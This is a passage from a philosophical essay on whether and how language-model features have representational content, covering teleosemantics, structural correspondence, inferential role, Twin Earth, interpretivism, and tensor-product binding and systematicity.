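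*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes five things that researchers call grounding. *Referential* grounding connects a representation to what it is about. The other four connect it to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to what the speakers in a conversation share, or to a knowledge base. These four lead only to further representations, which themselves need a connection to the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only referential grounding is relevant to the grounding problem, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

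The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for referential grounding, both from teleosemantics. A state must stand in suitable causal-informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The authors think language models easily meet the first condition. People who interact with the world write the training text, so the text carries information about it. Similarly, most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because they have learned about it from others.

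The second condition is harder. *The Vector Grounding Problem* distinguishes a model's *proximate* function, predicting the next token, from *ultimate* functions that this prediction may serve. Success at the proximate function depends only on text, but an ultimate function may be world-involving, meaning that success depends on the world outside the text.

The authors' main argument concerns fine-tuning on human feedback. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one. Direct preference optimisation then adjusts the model to make the preferred answer A more probable and the rejected answer B less probable, by reducing

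−log σ(β[log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B))]).

Here p is the model's current probability for an answer, p₀ is its probability before this training, β is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Training will tend to preserve states that help the model give true answers, because those states carry information about the relevant facts. Carrying that information thereby becomes their function, and when the model later gives a false answer, it has failed by a standard that depends on the world. The model doesn't need to be very accurate, since a state can have a function that it often fails to perform.

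They argue more tentatively that pre-training, the initial training on text prediction, can sometimes be enough. There are many more ways of describing a situation than there are situations. If 100 facts can each be phrased in 50 ways, a model that memorises sentences has to store 5,000, while one that separates facts from phrasings needs only 100 facts and 50 patterns. Training on prediction therefore favours internal states that track the situations the text describes. Their strongest example is the Othello model, whose internal board state helps it predict legal moves. They stress that Othello has a fixed set of pieces and strict rules, unlike most subjects people write about, and expect the argument to work only in limited domains.

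A third possible source is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 examples of colour words paired with numerical colour codes, and it could then give codes for other colour words. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, success at a task like this depends on the world outside the model, although the function the task provides lasts only as long as the prompt.

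On this account, connecting a model to a camera or a robot body does not guarantee that its states refer to things in the world. CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions, is a doubtful candidate for referential grounding because it is trained only to do that matching. SayCan uses a language model to break instructions to a robot into steps, but its designers did not train the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the body adds nothing to the content of the language model's states.

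### Text, beliefs or the world?

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that fine-tuning, a "relatively marginal procedure", should determine whether a model has content, since models that have only been pre-trained are already impressive. *The Vector Grounding Problem* replies that being impressive is different from having content, since simple organisms have states with content and a complex system could produce impressive outputs without any. This answers the objection as stated, but it has an uncomfortable consequence. A direction may acquire content during fine-tuning even if it responds to the same texts and has the same effects before and after.

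Grindrod proposes asking whether the model's words are meaningful instead of asking about mental content. Words belong to a language that existed before any particular speaker, so a model might use "Paris" meaningfully by joining an existing practice. He develops the idea using Millikan's theory of language and Gareth Evans's account of naming, on which models can use names but cannot play the part of the people who sustain the practice of naming something. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns that an appeal to inherited use can make reference too thin, reducing it to a historical line from a token through the training data to some person's use and then to an object. A more basic limitation is that Grindrod's proposal explains how the output "Golden Gate Bridge" could refer to the bridge, but not what a feature represents, because a direction in the residual stream is not a word in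 any public language.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, accepts the teleosemantic standard but concludes that features in pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing human beliefs, as expressed in the text and in the judges' annotations. The paper adds that a system may not need states directed at the world to be competent about it, at least where understanding is concerned.

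The conclusion about pre-training is most plausible for word embeddings, the fixed vectors that stand for words. Mallory (2026) gives an account on which their descriptive contents are facts about the contexts in which words occur. There is a mathematical reason to take this seriously. Grindrod cites Levy and Goldberg's 2014 finding that the vectors from Word2vec, a well-known method for making embeddings, implicitly encode a table of the pointwise mutual information between words and contexts:

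PMI(w, c) = log₂ [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))].

If "purr" appears near "cat" 50 times as often as chance would predict, their pointwise mutual information is log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. Learning vectors for "cat" and "purr" that fit this number reduces the training loss whether or not cats purr. If the training text consistently said that cats bark, the same training would produce vectors that fit "bark", and those vectors would be correct by the only standard the training applied.

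This may not carry over to the middle layers of a large model. Vectors there depend on the whole preceding passage, and by the argument about facts and phrasings, tracking something more general than which words go together should help the model predict text. Still, a text depends most directly on what its writer believed. If most writers repeat a popular mistake, a model predicts their text better by tracking the mistake than the facts.

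A similar argument applies to fine-tuning. The preference formula has no term for the state of the world, which can affect the result only through the judge's choice of which answer is A. If the judge is mistaken in 50 of 1,000 comparisons, an internal state that tracks the truth would favour the rewarded answer 950 times, while one that tracks the judge's beliefs would favour it every time. The toad's case is different because a fly feeds it whatever anyone believes about flies.

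This is a good reason not to infer that a feature represents facts about the world merely because a company asked its judges to reward accuracy. But it doesn't establish that the feature represents the judges' beliefs instead. A pupil whose teacher is wrong about one question in twenty still learns about uranium, and it would be strange to say that all her new thoughts are about the teacher. The judges are right 950 times largely because the world shaped their beliefs, so an explanation of why a state persisted can include the facts behind those beliefs. As with the fly and the protein, both descriptions of what is represented, the facts and the judges' beliefs, fit most of the history, and teleosemantics needs a further principle to choose between them.

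This choice matters less for some newer systems. In a later commentary, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss models such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, whose training combines images and language with a robot's movements. They argue that at least some of these models' internal states persist because they help the system choose actions that change the world in the intended way. For example, a robot that has to grasp a cup benefits from a state that tracks where the cup is, rather than where people believe it is.

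### What a comparison before and after fine-tuning could show

The claim that fine-tuning redirects features is partly empirical. To test it, researchers could collect statements for which the most common claim in the training text, the judges' beliefs, and the truth do not all match. They could then find a direction in the pre-trained model that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false, and measure it on the collected statements before and after fine-tuning. If the direction matched the most common claim before fine-tuning and the judges' beliefs afterwards, that would support the ICML paper. If it matched the truth even where the judges were wrong, that would count against the paper's view of fine-tuning.

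A fair test would need a second copy of the model, fine-tuned for just as long on preferences unrelated to truth, such as a preference for shorter answers. Otherwise, any fine-tuning might have caused the change. Researchers would also have to check that they were measuring the same vehicle both times, because fine-tuning can change how later layers use a direction even if the direction stays the same. And they can only test for contents they have thought of. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's contents may be partly or fully "alien", following distinctions that help with prediction or reward but match no human concept.

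Experiments can also help identify by-products. If developers have saved copies of a model from different stages of training, researchers can remove a feature from each copy and measure how much the loss rises. If removing the feature never changes the loss, the feature probably did not persist because of anything it did, although another component could have compensated for its absence.

When two properties always occurred together in training, it is harder to test which one a state was selected for. Researchers can use new inputs that separate the properties to find out which one the state responds to now. The result is strong evidence about content on Neander's version but much weaker evidence on Millikan's, since a toad's readiness to snap at pellets doesn't make pellets food. Researchers could also retrain the model on data that separates the two properties, but the retrained model would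 have a different history, and so perhaps different contents.

### Designers' intentions and identical weights

Another view is that the relevant history consists of people's intentions. A corkscrew has the function of removing corks because someone made it for that purpose, without any selection among competing corkscrews. *The Vector Grounding Problem* itself notes that AI systems plausibly have functions to the same degree as other artefacts, given how many choices go into designing them. A rival proposal from the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology derives the functions of AI systems from the intentions of designers, deployers and users.

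This would settle the choice between truth and belief. If the designers want true answers, the judge's 50 mistakes are mistakes in the training, and a state that tracks them is malfunctioning. But designers rarely have intentions about a particular direction in the residual stream. At most, a feature could inherit a function from its contribution to what they want the whole system to do. A feature's content might also change while the weights stay the same. One company could use a model as a medical adviser and another could use the same model to write fiction. A state that helps the model produce false statements would be a fault in the first case and useful in the second. More fundamentally, the vector grounding problem is about whether a model's states have content independently of people's interpretations. Content that comes from people's intentions lacks that independence, although it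 may still be real, as the function of a corkscrew is.

Measuring activations could not settle whether intentions count, nor could it settle the best-known objection to teleosemantics, the Swampman story. In the story, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact duplicate of a living person. The duplicate has no evolutionary or personal history, so on a strict teleosemantic view its states have no functions and its "thoughts" are about nothing. Many people find this hard to believe, because the duplicate would walk, talk and answer questions just as the original does.

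*The Vector Grounding Problem* describes a machine version. Model M₁ was trained normally. Model M₂ was never trained, but its random initial weights happen to equal M₁'s final weights. The authors accept that M₂'s states represent nothing, because without a history of selection there is no objective basis for calling some of its outputs correct and others incorrect. They add that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give M₂ functions. In a second case, M₂ is only pre-trained and by luck ends up with the weights that M₁ reached after both pre-training and fine-tuning. M₂ then has whatever content pre-training can provide, but the states that owe their content to fine-tuning in M₁ have no content in M₂.

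The authors also say that the untrained M₂ lacks causal-informational relations to the world, at least at the moment of its creation. But M₂ acquires these relations as soon as someone runs it. Given a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge, the same direction becomes active in M₂ as in M₁, and a probe trained on one model works equally well on the other. Steering with the direction or removing it would also have the same effects in both models. The missing history must therefore account for the whole difference in content.

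If teleosemantics is right, interpretability researchers need to know how a model was trained as well as what happens inside it. Developers could often provide that training history. Someone who thinks M₂ represents the bridge just as M₁ does must hold that the content depends on something the two models share, such as the relations among their internal states.

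## Can a feature's relations to other internal states fix its content?

M₁ and M₂ have identical weights, so any two directions that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. On some theories, such relations fix a feature's content, whatever the model's history.

A map shows how relations might fix content. The distances between its dots are proportional to the distances between the cities, so a traveller can work out how far Paris is from Berlin by measuring between their dots. The dot for Berlin doesn't look like Berlin, and a star would work just as well.

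### Structural correspondence

On structural theories, a set of vehicles represents a set of things partly because relations among the vehicles mirror relations among the things. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, takes a precise definition from Nicholas Shea. Let V be a relation between vehicles and H a relation between things in the world. There is a structural correspondence if some function f maps the vehicles onto the things so that, for any two vehicles vᵢ and vⱼ,

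V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

In words, V holds between two vehicles exactly when H holds between the things they map to. A function that preserves relations in this way is a *homomorphism*. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory prefers this notion to the stricter notion of isomorphism because a homomorphism can map two vehicles to the same thing, so a network could have separate vectors for "New York" and "NYC".

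Suppose a network has the vectors (0, 0) for Lisbon, (2, 0) for Madrid, (5, 3) for Paris and (8, 5) for Berlin.

| Pair | Distance between vectors | Approximate distance between cities |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon–Madrid | 2.0 | 500 km |
| Paris–Berlin | 3.6 | 880 km |
| Madrid–Paris | 4.2 | 1,050 km |
| Lisbon–Paris | 5.8 | 1,450 km |
| Madrid–Berlin | 7.8 | 1,870 km |
| Lisbon–Berlin | 9.4 | 2,310 km |

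Let V be the relation "less than 4 apart" between vectors, and H the relation "less than 1,000 km apart" between cities. Both relations hold for Lisbon–Madrid and Paris–Berlin and for no other pair, so mapping each vector to its city is a homomorphism. The vectors also preserve the order of all six distances. If Berlin's vector were (3, 1), it would be closer to Madrid's than to Paris's, and the network would misrepresent where Berlin is.

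The relation between the vehicles can be something other than distance, such as the strength of their connections. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots excite each other strongly, so connection strength corresponds to nearness in space.

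### Why correspondences are cheap

The mathematician Max Newman argued in 1928 that structural correspondences are too easy to find. If we assign a coin to each of four cities and call two coins "linked" when their cities are less than 1,000 km apart, the coins correspond to the cities but don't represent them. The same method works for any structure and any collection with enough members.

If we exclude artificial relations such as being "linked" and count only real ones such as the distance between two vectors, we rule out the coins, but many other rivals remain. For example, the gaps between the years 1900, 1920, 1960 and 1990 (20, 30, 40, 60, 70 and 90 years) come in the same order as the distances in the table. The geometry alone therefore doesn't determine whether the vectors represent four cities or four years.

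Comparing several models doesn't solve this problem. Huh and colleagues (2024) found that the geometries of different models become more alike as the models get larger and better, and suggested that the models are converging on the structure of a single reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that two models can share a geometry even if nothing settles what it represents. They also report that Gröger and colleagues (2026) found more opportunities for chance similarity in larger models. Controlling for this removed much of the measured convergence, though some similarities at a more local level remained.

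### Correspondences that a system uses

The usual answer to Newman is that a correspondence grounds content only if the system uses it to succeed at some task. Shea defends a version of this view, as do Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski. Artiga draws a test from their work. If strengthening the correspondence makes the system more likely to succeed, and weakening it makes success less likely, that is some evidence that the system uses the correspondence.

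The primary visual cortex may contain a correspondence that the brain doesn't use. Cells that respond to neighbouring points in the visual field lie near each other, so the cortex contains a map of the visual field. But Artiga notes that the arrangement may exist only because short connections use less energy. In that case, moving the cells without changing their connections would leave vision as good as before.

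The distances between the four city vectors could go unused in the same way. One network might calculate distances between vectors to determine which of two cities is closer to Paris, while another might recognise each vector separately and look up the city's country. We could scatter the second network's vectors at random and adjust the next layer to recognise them in their new positions without changing the answers, so that network doesn't use the distances.

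Transformers have a mechanism for using such relations. Mallory points out that attention heads calculate inner products between vectors. Older recurrent networks, which compress all earlier input into one vector, have no comparable operation. Researchers still have to check case by case which relations a model uses.

Even very simple systems can meet this requirement. On Artiga's account, a bee that learns to associate yellow with nectar meets it, because the association helps the bee find food only if yellow flowers tend to contain nectar.

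### Colour and geographical space in language models

Williams asks whether structural correspondences could give language models contents about the world, even if the models only receive and produce text. One of his examples is colour. Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave prompts containing colour words to BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, language models trained only on text. They compared the models' activations with CIELAB, a coordinate system in which similar colours lie close together, and found a modest but statistically significant match.

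Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found a match between geography and the activations of Llama-2 models. Linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from these activations with an R² (the share of variation the predictions account for) of 0.88 to 0.91.

Williams thinks such findings could have another explanation. Words for similar colours, or for neighbouring places, tend to occur in similar texts. The activations may match the colours and places only because they mirror these patterns in language.

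Later results make this rival more plausible. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the geographical analysis with word embeddings, which reflect only how words occur together. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Vectors for individual Wikipedia entries, which distinguish between places with the same name, reached 0.79, compared with about 0.9 for Llama-2-7B on the same places. Llama-2 was much more precise, with a median error of 758 km rather than 2,448 km.

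Barenholtz also found that a high R² requires little more than sorting places into countries. Guessing that each place is at its country's average location gives an R² of about 0.96. Within countries, Llama-2's decoded positions correlated with the real ones at only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. But when Barenholtz removed everything that country membership could predict and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Llama-2's activations therefore contain some information about where places lie within a country, which the original probe had mostly missed.

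Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why text produces these geometries. Suppose that how often two month names occur together, relative to chance, depends only on how many months apart they are. They prove that the main components of the word vectors then form a circle. Up to scale, month m has the coordinates

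(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)).

The remaining components are faster waves of the same kind, with smaller amplitudes. A similar argument applies to places if the chance of two place names occurring together depends on the distance between the places.

The circle survived even when Karkada and colleagues deleted all the co-occurrences between month names from their data. They attribute this to the time of year affecting many other words. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. The statistics therefore have this structure partly because of the seasons, which makes the contrast between language and the world less sharp. This still leaves open whether the network uses the circle.

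Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models use wave-like structure of this kind to add months. A model could answer "What is five months after November?" by starting at November's position on the circle (330 degrees) and adding 150 degrees to reach April's (120 degrees). Its success would then depend on the relations it uses between vectors matching the calendar. However, "April" is also the most probable next word, so its success could equally depend on those relations matching how people write about months.

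For geography, Williams discusses an experiment in which Chen and colleagues (2023) pushed a model's activation for a city away from the position that a probe associated with the city's real coordinates. The model became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activation towards that position helped only slightly. The experiment shows that the activation's position matters, but not necessarily that its relations to other cities' activations do. A model that looks up countries could have failed just because it processed the altered activation as another city's.

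A separate study by Merullo and colleagues (2024) is more directly about relations. They extracted a vector that a model adds when it outputs Warsaw as the capital of Poland. Adding the same vector when the model was about to output "China" could make it output "Beijing" instead, though the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams tentatively suggests that the model may calculate the offset from "France" to "Paris" and apply it to "Poland".

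Neither study tests the rival explanation. To test it, Williams proposes altering the activations once to fit the facts better and once to fit the language statistics better, then comparing the effects on performance. This works only where the facts and the statistics differ. For instance, Canberra is Australia's capital, but texts about Australia probably mention Sydney more often.

What counts as better performance depends on the model's task. Williams, like the teleosemanticists, derives that task from the model's training. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków but most people hadn't heard, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would succeed at predicting text but fail at telling the truth, if fine-tuning had given it that task. Williams adds that even a purely predictive model might use real geography as an intermediate step. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, it could start from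 the correct capitals and then introduce mistakes.

To label a direction "latitude", a researcher therefore needs a high R² and also evidence that the model uses the order of places along the direction, and that real latitude explains the model's success better than patterns in text do.

### Inferential role

Structural theories compare relations inside a network with relations outside it. *Inferential-role* theories instead hold that a state's content depends on what leads to it and what it leads to in the system's reasoning. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, illustrates the idea with the bishop in chess. A bishop is the piece that moves and captures along diagonals, and it doesn't need to refer to anything outside the game. Similarly, part of what "insect" means is that "ants are insects" implies "ants are animals". Ned Block is a well-known defender of this approach, and Piantadosi and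 Hill (2022) applied it to language models.

A researcher who accepts such a theory would pay less attention to the inputs that activate a feature and more to what the model infers from it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature would be correctly named if it led the model to infer San Francisco for questions about location, orange for questions about colour, and steel for questions about materials.

The theory must specify which inferences count toward a feature's content. If they all do, fine-tuning that changes any of the model's conclusions about the bridge also changes the feature's content, and two models rarely have features with the same content. If only some count, we need a principle for selecting them.

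Role alone also seems to leave reference undetermined. If a model is trained only on sentences such as "if the cup is to the left of the plate, the plate is to the right of the cup", swapping "left" and "right" everywhere turns every valid inference into another valid one. The features for the two words therefore have symmetric roles, and those roles don't determine which feature represents left. More text would help distinguish them, for example by mentioning that most people write with their right hand, but this identifies the right side only if the features for people, writing and hands already refer to something. Chalmers likewise says that use-based theories often leave content indeterminate, although they handle abstract concepts better than informational theories do.

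Lyre describes an extension of the theory, which he credits to Block. A "short-arm" role stops at the boundary of the system, while a "long-arm" role includes the system's interactions with the outside world. For a robot that turns towards things on its left, the long-arm roles of the two features clearly differ. But under this extension, content no longer depends only on relations between internal states.

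### Twin Earth and narrow content

Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment (1975) challenges every theory on which content depends only on what is inside a system. On Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers and taps looks and tastes like water but is a different substance, XYZ. Putnam argued that "water" refers to H₂O when we say it and to XYZ when our twins say it, even though nothing inside the speakers' heads accounts for the difference.

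Chalmers considers what Putnam's argument would mean for AI systems. Suppose engineers on both planets train the same kind of network, from the same initial weights, on texts that match word for word. The trained networks will be identical, and the same direction will be active in both when they read about water. But if the argument extends to networks, that direction represents H₂O in one and XYZ in the other. Unlike M₂, both networks were trained, so the difference comes from their environments. Then someone with complete access to the weights and activations couldn't determine what the feature represents without knowing which planet the network came from.

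Chalmers replies that researchers could include facts about the environment in their evidence, although it isn't obvious in advance which facts they would need, and some may be unknown. They could instead restrict themselves to *narrow content*, which depends only on a system's internal states. Chalmers holds that mental states have narrow content as well as the "wide" content that varies with the environment. As a compromise, researchers could use environmental facts where they are available and descriptions elsewhere. For example, they could replace the label "water" with "the clear liquid around here", which fits both networks.

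This hardly weakens explanations of the networks' behaviour. If both networks output advice for a thirsty person to find a river, the description explains that output equally well on either planet. But "around here" is harder to interpret for a language model than for a person, because the model may run in a data centre far from the people who wrote its training texts. "Here" presumably has to mean where those people live, which again depends on facts outside the model.

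For most features, this makes little practical difference, because models are trained on text about the same world. It matters more for names. If two towns have the same name and their local newspapers describe them in the same words, a feature for "the town with the old mill" could have the same narrow content in two models, each trained on one town's newspaper, but refer to different towns.

### Interpreting the whole system

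All these theories are attempts to give content to individual states, while interpretivists start with the system as a whole. They hold that a system believes and wants whatever the best overall interpretation assigns to it. Donald Davidson introduced the project of "radical interpretation" in 1973, in which the interpreter can use only a person's behaviour. David Lewis replied in 1974 with a version in which the interpreter knows all the physical facts about an imaginary man named Karl and must work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. Daniel Dennett later developed his own behavioural approach.

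Suppose a model gives the correct capital for 95 of 100 countries. It may have mostly accurate beliefs and aim to tell the truth. Or it may have false beliefs about those 95 capitals and aim to deceive, but happen to give the right answers. Both interpretations fit the answers, but the first makes much better sense of the model as a whole.

But behaviour alone may not be enough. Lyre discusses Block's example of "Blockhead", a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. An interpreter restricted to behaviour would have to attribute to Blockhead the same beliefs as a person who said the same things. For AI, Chalmers proposes a version closer to Lewis's, in which the interpreter can use the network's structure, weights, activations and history, and relevant facts about its environment.

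On this view, a feature's label is part of a larger interpretation of the model and can be wrong even if it fits the inputs that activate the feature. If calling a feature "Golden Gate Bridge" forces us to attribute bizarre beliefs or goals to the model to explain its answers, that counts against the label. If two complete interpretations are equally good but label the feature differently, an interpretivist can conclude there is no further fact about which label is correct.

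### Pluralism about content

We may not have to choose one theory for every state. Chalmers reports that philosophers increasingly combine information and use, and his own theory relies on something like information for perception and on inferential role for thought. Lyre holds that grounding comes in degrees along three dimensions, and thinks language models have reasonable functional grounding, weak social grounding and indirect causal grounding through the people who wrote their training data. Mallory adds that a single network can contain several kinds of vehicle. Some of a model's token codes may be arbitrary labels, while the distances between its activation vectors carry content of their own.

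Pluralism lets a researcher use different evidence for different labels. An edge detector can be labelled largely by what activates it, but labelling a feature "therefore" requires evidence about the conclusions the model draws. The two kinds of evidence may also conflict for a single feature. If many famous bridges activate the Golden Gate feature, but it leads the model only to conclusions that are true of the Golden Gate Bridge, the information it carries supports the wider label and its inferential role supports the narrower one. A pluralist can accept both labels, provided the researcher specifies which kind of content each describes.

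## What would make a network's representations structured?

Correctly labelling a direction "cats" doesn't explain how the network represents that cats chase dogs. Williams and colleagues ask how simple vehicles, such as those for objects and properties, combine into complex vehicles that represent facts. The content *cats chase dogs* is structured, because rearranging its parts gives a different content, *dogs chase cats*. A vehicle could represent this content without having parts itself, for example if it were a single unit that became active only for this fact.

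### The binding problem

In the simplest version of the linear representation hypothesis, a network encodes a sentence as the sum of one vector per concept. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for cats, (0, 1) for dogs and (1, 1) for chase:

cats chase dogs: (1, 0) + (1, 1) + (0, 1) = (2, 2)

dogs chase cats: (0, 1) + (1, 1) + (1, 0) = (2, 2)

A later layer that receives only (2, 2) cannot determine who is chasing whom, and extra dimensions would not help. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that the same problem arises in arithmetic, where 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4, and in logic, where "if P, then Q" differs from "if Q, then P".

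To solve the binding problem, the network has to mark which filler (cats or dogs) goes with which role (subject or object). Adding a vector for each role isn't enough, since cats + subject + dogs + object is the same sum as dogs + subject + cats + object. The network needs an operation whose result changes when the fillers swap roles.

### Tensor product representations

Paul Smolensky proposed the *tensor product representation* in 1990. It multiplies every coordinate of a filler vector by every coordinate of its role vector. The products form a matrix with one row per filler coordinate and one column per role coordinate. The method then adds the matrices for all the filler–role pairs.

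Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (1, 1). We leave out the verb for now. A semicolon separates the rows of each matrix.

| Sentence | Subject matrix | Object matrix | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | [1 0; 0 0] | [0 0; 1 1] | [1 0; 1 1] |
| dogs chase cats | [0 0; 1 0] | [1 1; 0 0] | [1 1; 1 0] |

The two sentences now have different codes. To recover a filler, we take the inner product of each row with an *unbinding vector* for the role. The unbinding vector for the subject is (1, −1), because its inner product with the subject role is 1 and with the object role is 0. The unbinding vector for the object is (0, 1).

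The rows of the matrix for "cats chase dogs" are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their inner products with (1, −1) are 1 and 0, which gives (1, 0), the vector for cats. Their inner products with (0, 1) are 0 and 1, which gives (0, 1), the vector for dogs. Applying the same two vectors to the other matrix gives dogs as the subject and cats as the object. Reading the subject of the first sentence with the subject role vector itself would give (1, 1), a mixture of cats and dogs.

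In general, for fillers f₁ to f_n in roles r₁ to r_n,

M = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + f_n ⊗ r_n,

and unbinding role k gives

M u_k = f₁(r₁ · u_k) + … + f_n(r_n · u_k) = f_k.

The last step requires u_k to have an inner product of 1 with its own role and 0 with every other role. Such vectors exist for all the roles exactly when the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a sum of multiples of the others. Adding a verb role of (0, 1) to the example breaks this condition, because the object role (1, 1) is then the sum of the subject and verb roles. Reading with (0, 1) now gives the sum of the verb and the object. A third role dimension would allow all three role vectors to be independent. McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can still be quite accurate in practice when the role vectors are not independent.

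A network can also use the same matrix to find a filler's role. *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, by the philosopher Marcello Guarini (1996), describes a network that does this. Taking the inner product of each column of the matrix for "cats chase dogs" with the vector for cats gives (1, 0), the subject role. Using the vector for dogs instead gives (1, 1), the object role. This recovers the roles exactly because the two filler vectors are perpendicular and have length 1.

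A network's activations form a vector rather than a matrix, so McCoy and colleagues add a further step:

h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + f_n ⊗ r_n) + b.

W mixes the entries of the matrix into a vector of the right size, and b shifts the result. If W always maps different matrices to different vectors, a later layer can undo the mixing. The code could therefore be perfectly regular even if no single neuron had a recognisable meaning.

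Fillers can themselves be complex. In Guarini's example, a vector for *loving Jill* fills the role of verb phrase. However, nesting makes the codes larger. If the filler is a matrix with four entries, its product with a two-coordinate role vector has eight, and each further level doubles the number unless the network compresses the result.

### A separate feature for every pairing

A network could also solve the binding problem without composing anything, by having a separate, unrelated feature for every pairing of word and role, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. This is the *atomic-pairing hypothesis*. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would then activate different features, so the sums of those features would differ. A feature labeled "cats-as-subject" need not have parts just because its label does. Fodor and Pylyshyn warned against confusing the two in *Connectionism and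 Cognitive Architecture* (1988), since the labels that researchers write on a network's units don't affect how it runs.

McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to work this way, partly because it would require so many features. This objection is weak for simple sentences. With 10,000 nouns and two roles, a network would need 20,000 features, one for each noun in each role, while a tensor product code would need 10,002 vectors, one for each noun and one for each role. Superposition could easily accommodate the difference.

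Fodor and Pylyshyn show that the number of features needed grows much faster once sentences have two clauses. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would activate John-as-agent, Bill-as-agent, Mary-as-patient and Sally-as-patient, along with *loves* and *hates*. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" would activate the same features. To tell these sentences apart, the network would need more specific features, such as John-as-agent-of-loving-Mary. A thousand names and a hundred verbs give 1,000 × 100 × 1,000, or 100 million, such features. Even these could not distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary". Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the number of features would approach the number of sentences in the language.

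A tensor product code whose only roles are agent, verb and patient also fails to distinguish the two-clause sentences. But it can build more specific roles by combining vectors, for example by multiplying the vector for *agent* by one for *first clause*. Three basic roles and ten clause positions then require 13 vectors, whereas separate roles for each clause would require 30.

The two hypotheses also make different predictions about new pairings. Suppose a network has encountered "scientists" only as an object, and its code for that pairing is [2 2; 1 1]. Unbinding with (0, 1) gives the filler vector (2, 1), and multiplying this by the subject role gives [2 0; 1 0]. The tensor product hypothesis therefore predicts the code for scientists-as-subject before the network has encountered that pairing. Under the atomic hypothesis, the code could be any vector, or the network might have no code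 for the pairing.

Once training has included a word in a given role, the network can learn an atomic feature for that pairing, so the difference between structured and atomic representations shows up only in held-out combinations. McCoy and colleagues report that the codes they fitted to networks do extend to such combinations. If the features for one word in different roles resemble each other regularly enough to predict the feature for a held-out combination, they are no longer atomic.

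### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing about human minds, against connectionists, who modelled thinking with neural networks. They began by observing that people who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They call this connection between abilities *systematicity*. Native speakers don't have the gaps that someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book could have. Such a person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

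Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". We would expect this if sentences are built from words and phrases by general rules, because the two sentences have the same parts and the same form. If each sentence were an unanalysable whole, understanding one would be no more connected to understanding the other than understanding "rabbit" is to understanding "tree". Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the same reasoning to thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so they conclude that the mental representations behind the two thoughts must be made of the same parts. They expect this to hold for animals as well. It would be strange if an animal could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle, but could never learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square.

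The argument also requires the parts to contribute roughly the same meaning wherever they occur. The words in "brown cow" do this, but knowing what "kick" and "bucket" mean is little help in understanding the idiom "kick the bucket".

An older argument starts from *productivity*, the apparently unlimited number of thoughts a person could have. Unlike the argument from systematicity, it requires setting aside the limits of memory and time, which many connectionists refused to do.

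Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that a mind with these abilities must have a classical architecture, in which complex representations literally contain simpler ones as parts and processes are sensitive to that structure. For example, a classical machine can have a rule that turns any expression of the form "P and Q" into P. The rule works however long P is, because it depends only on the expression's form. In the simplest connectionist machine, a unit labelled "A and B" activates a unit labelled "A". The first unit doesn't contain the second, and the connection between them has no bearing on whether a unit labelled "C and D" activates one labelled "C".

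Spreading a representation over many neurons doesn't give it parts in the relevant sense, since the individual neurons may represent nothing. Analysing a concept into simpler features isn't enough either. *Has a handle* may be one of the features that define *cup*, but it isn't part of the concept the way "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary".

The systematicity argument has a weaker starting point when applied to trained networks, because we have to test whether a particular language model has the paired abilities. If it does, the explanation may be that its training text contained a huge number of names in both positions.

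### Structure without literal parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument seems to leave connectionists two options. *Systematicity redux*, a later defence of the argument, presents them as a dilemma. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they are inadequate as models of the mind, but if they explain it by running a classical system, they only implement the theory they were supposed to replace.

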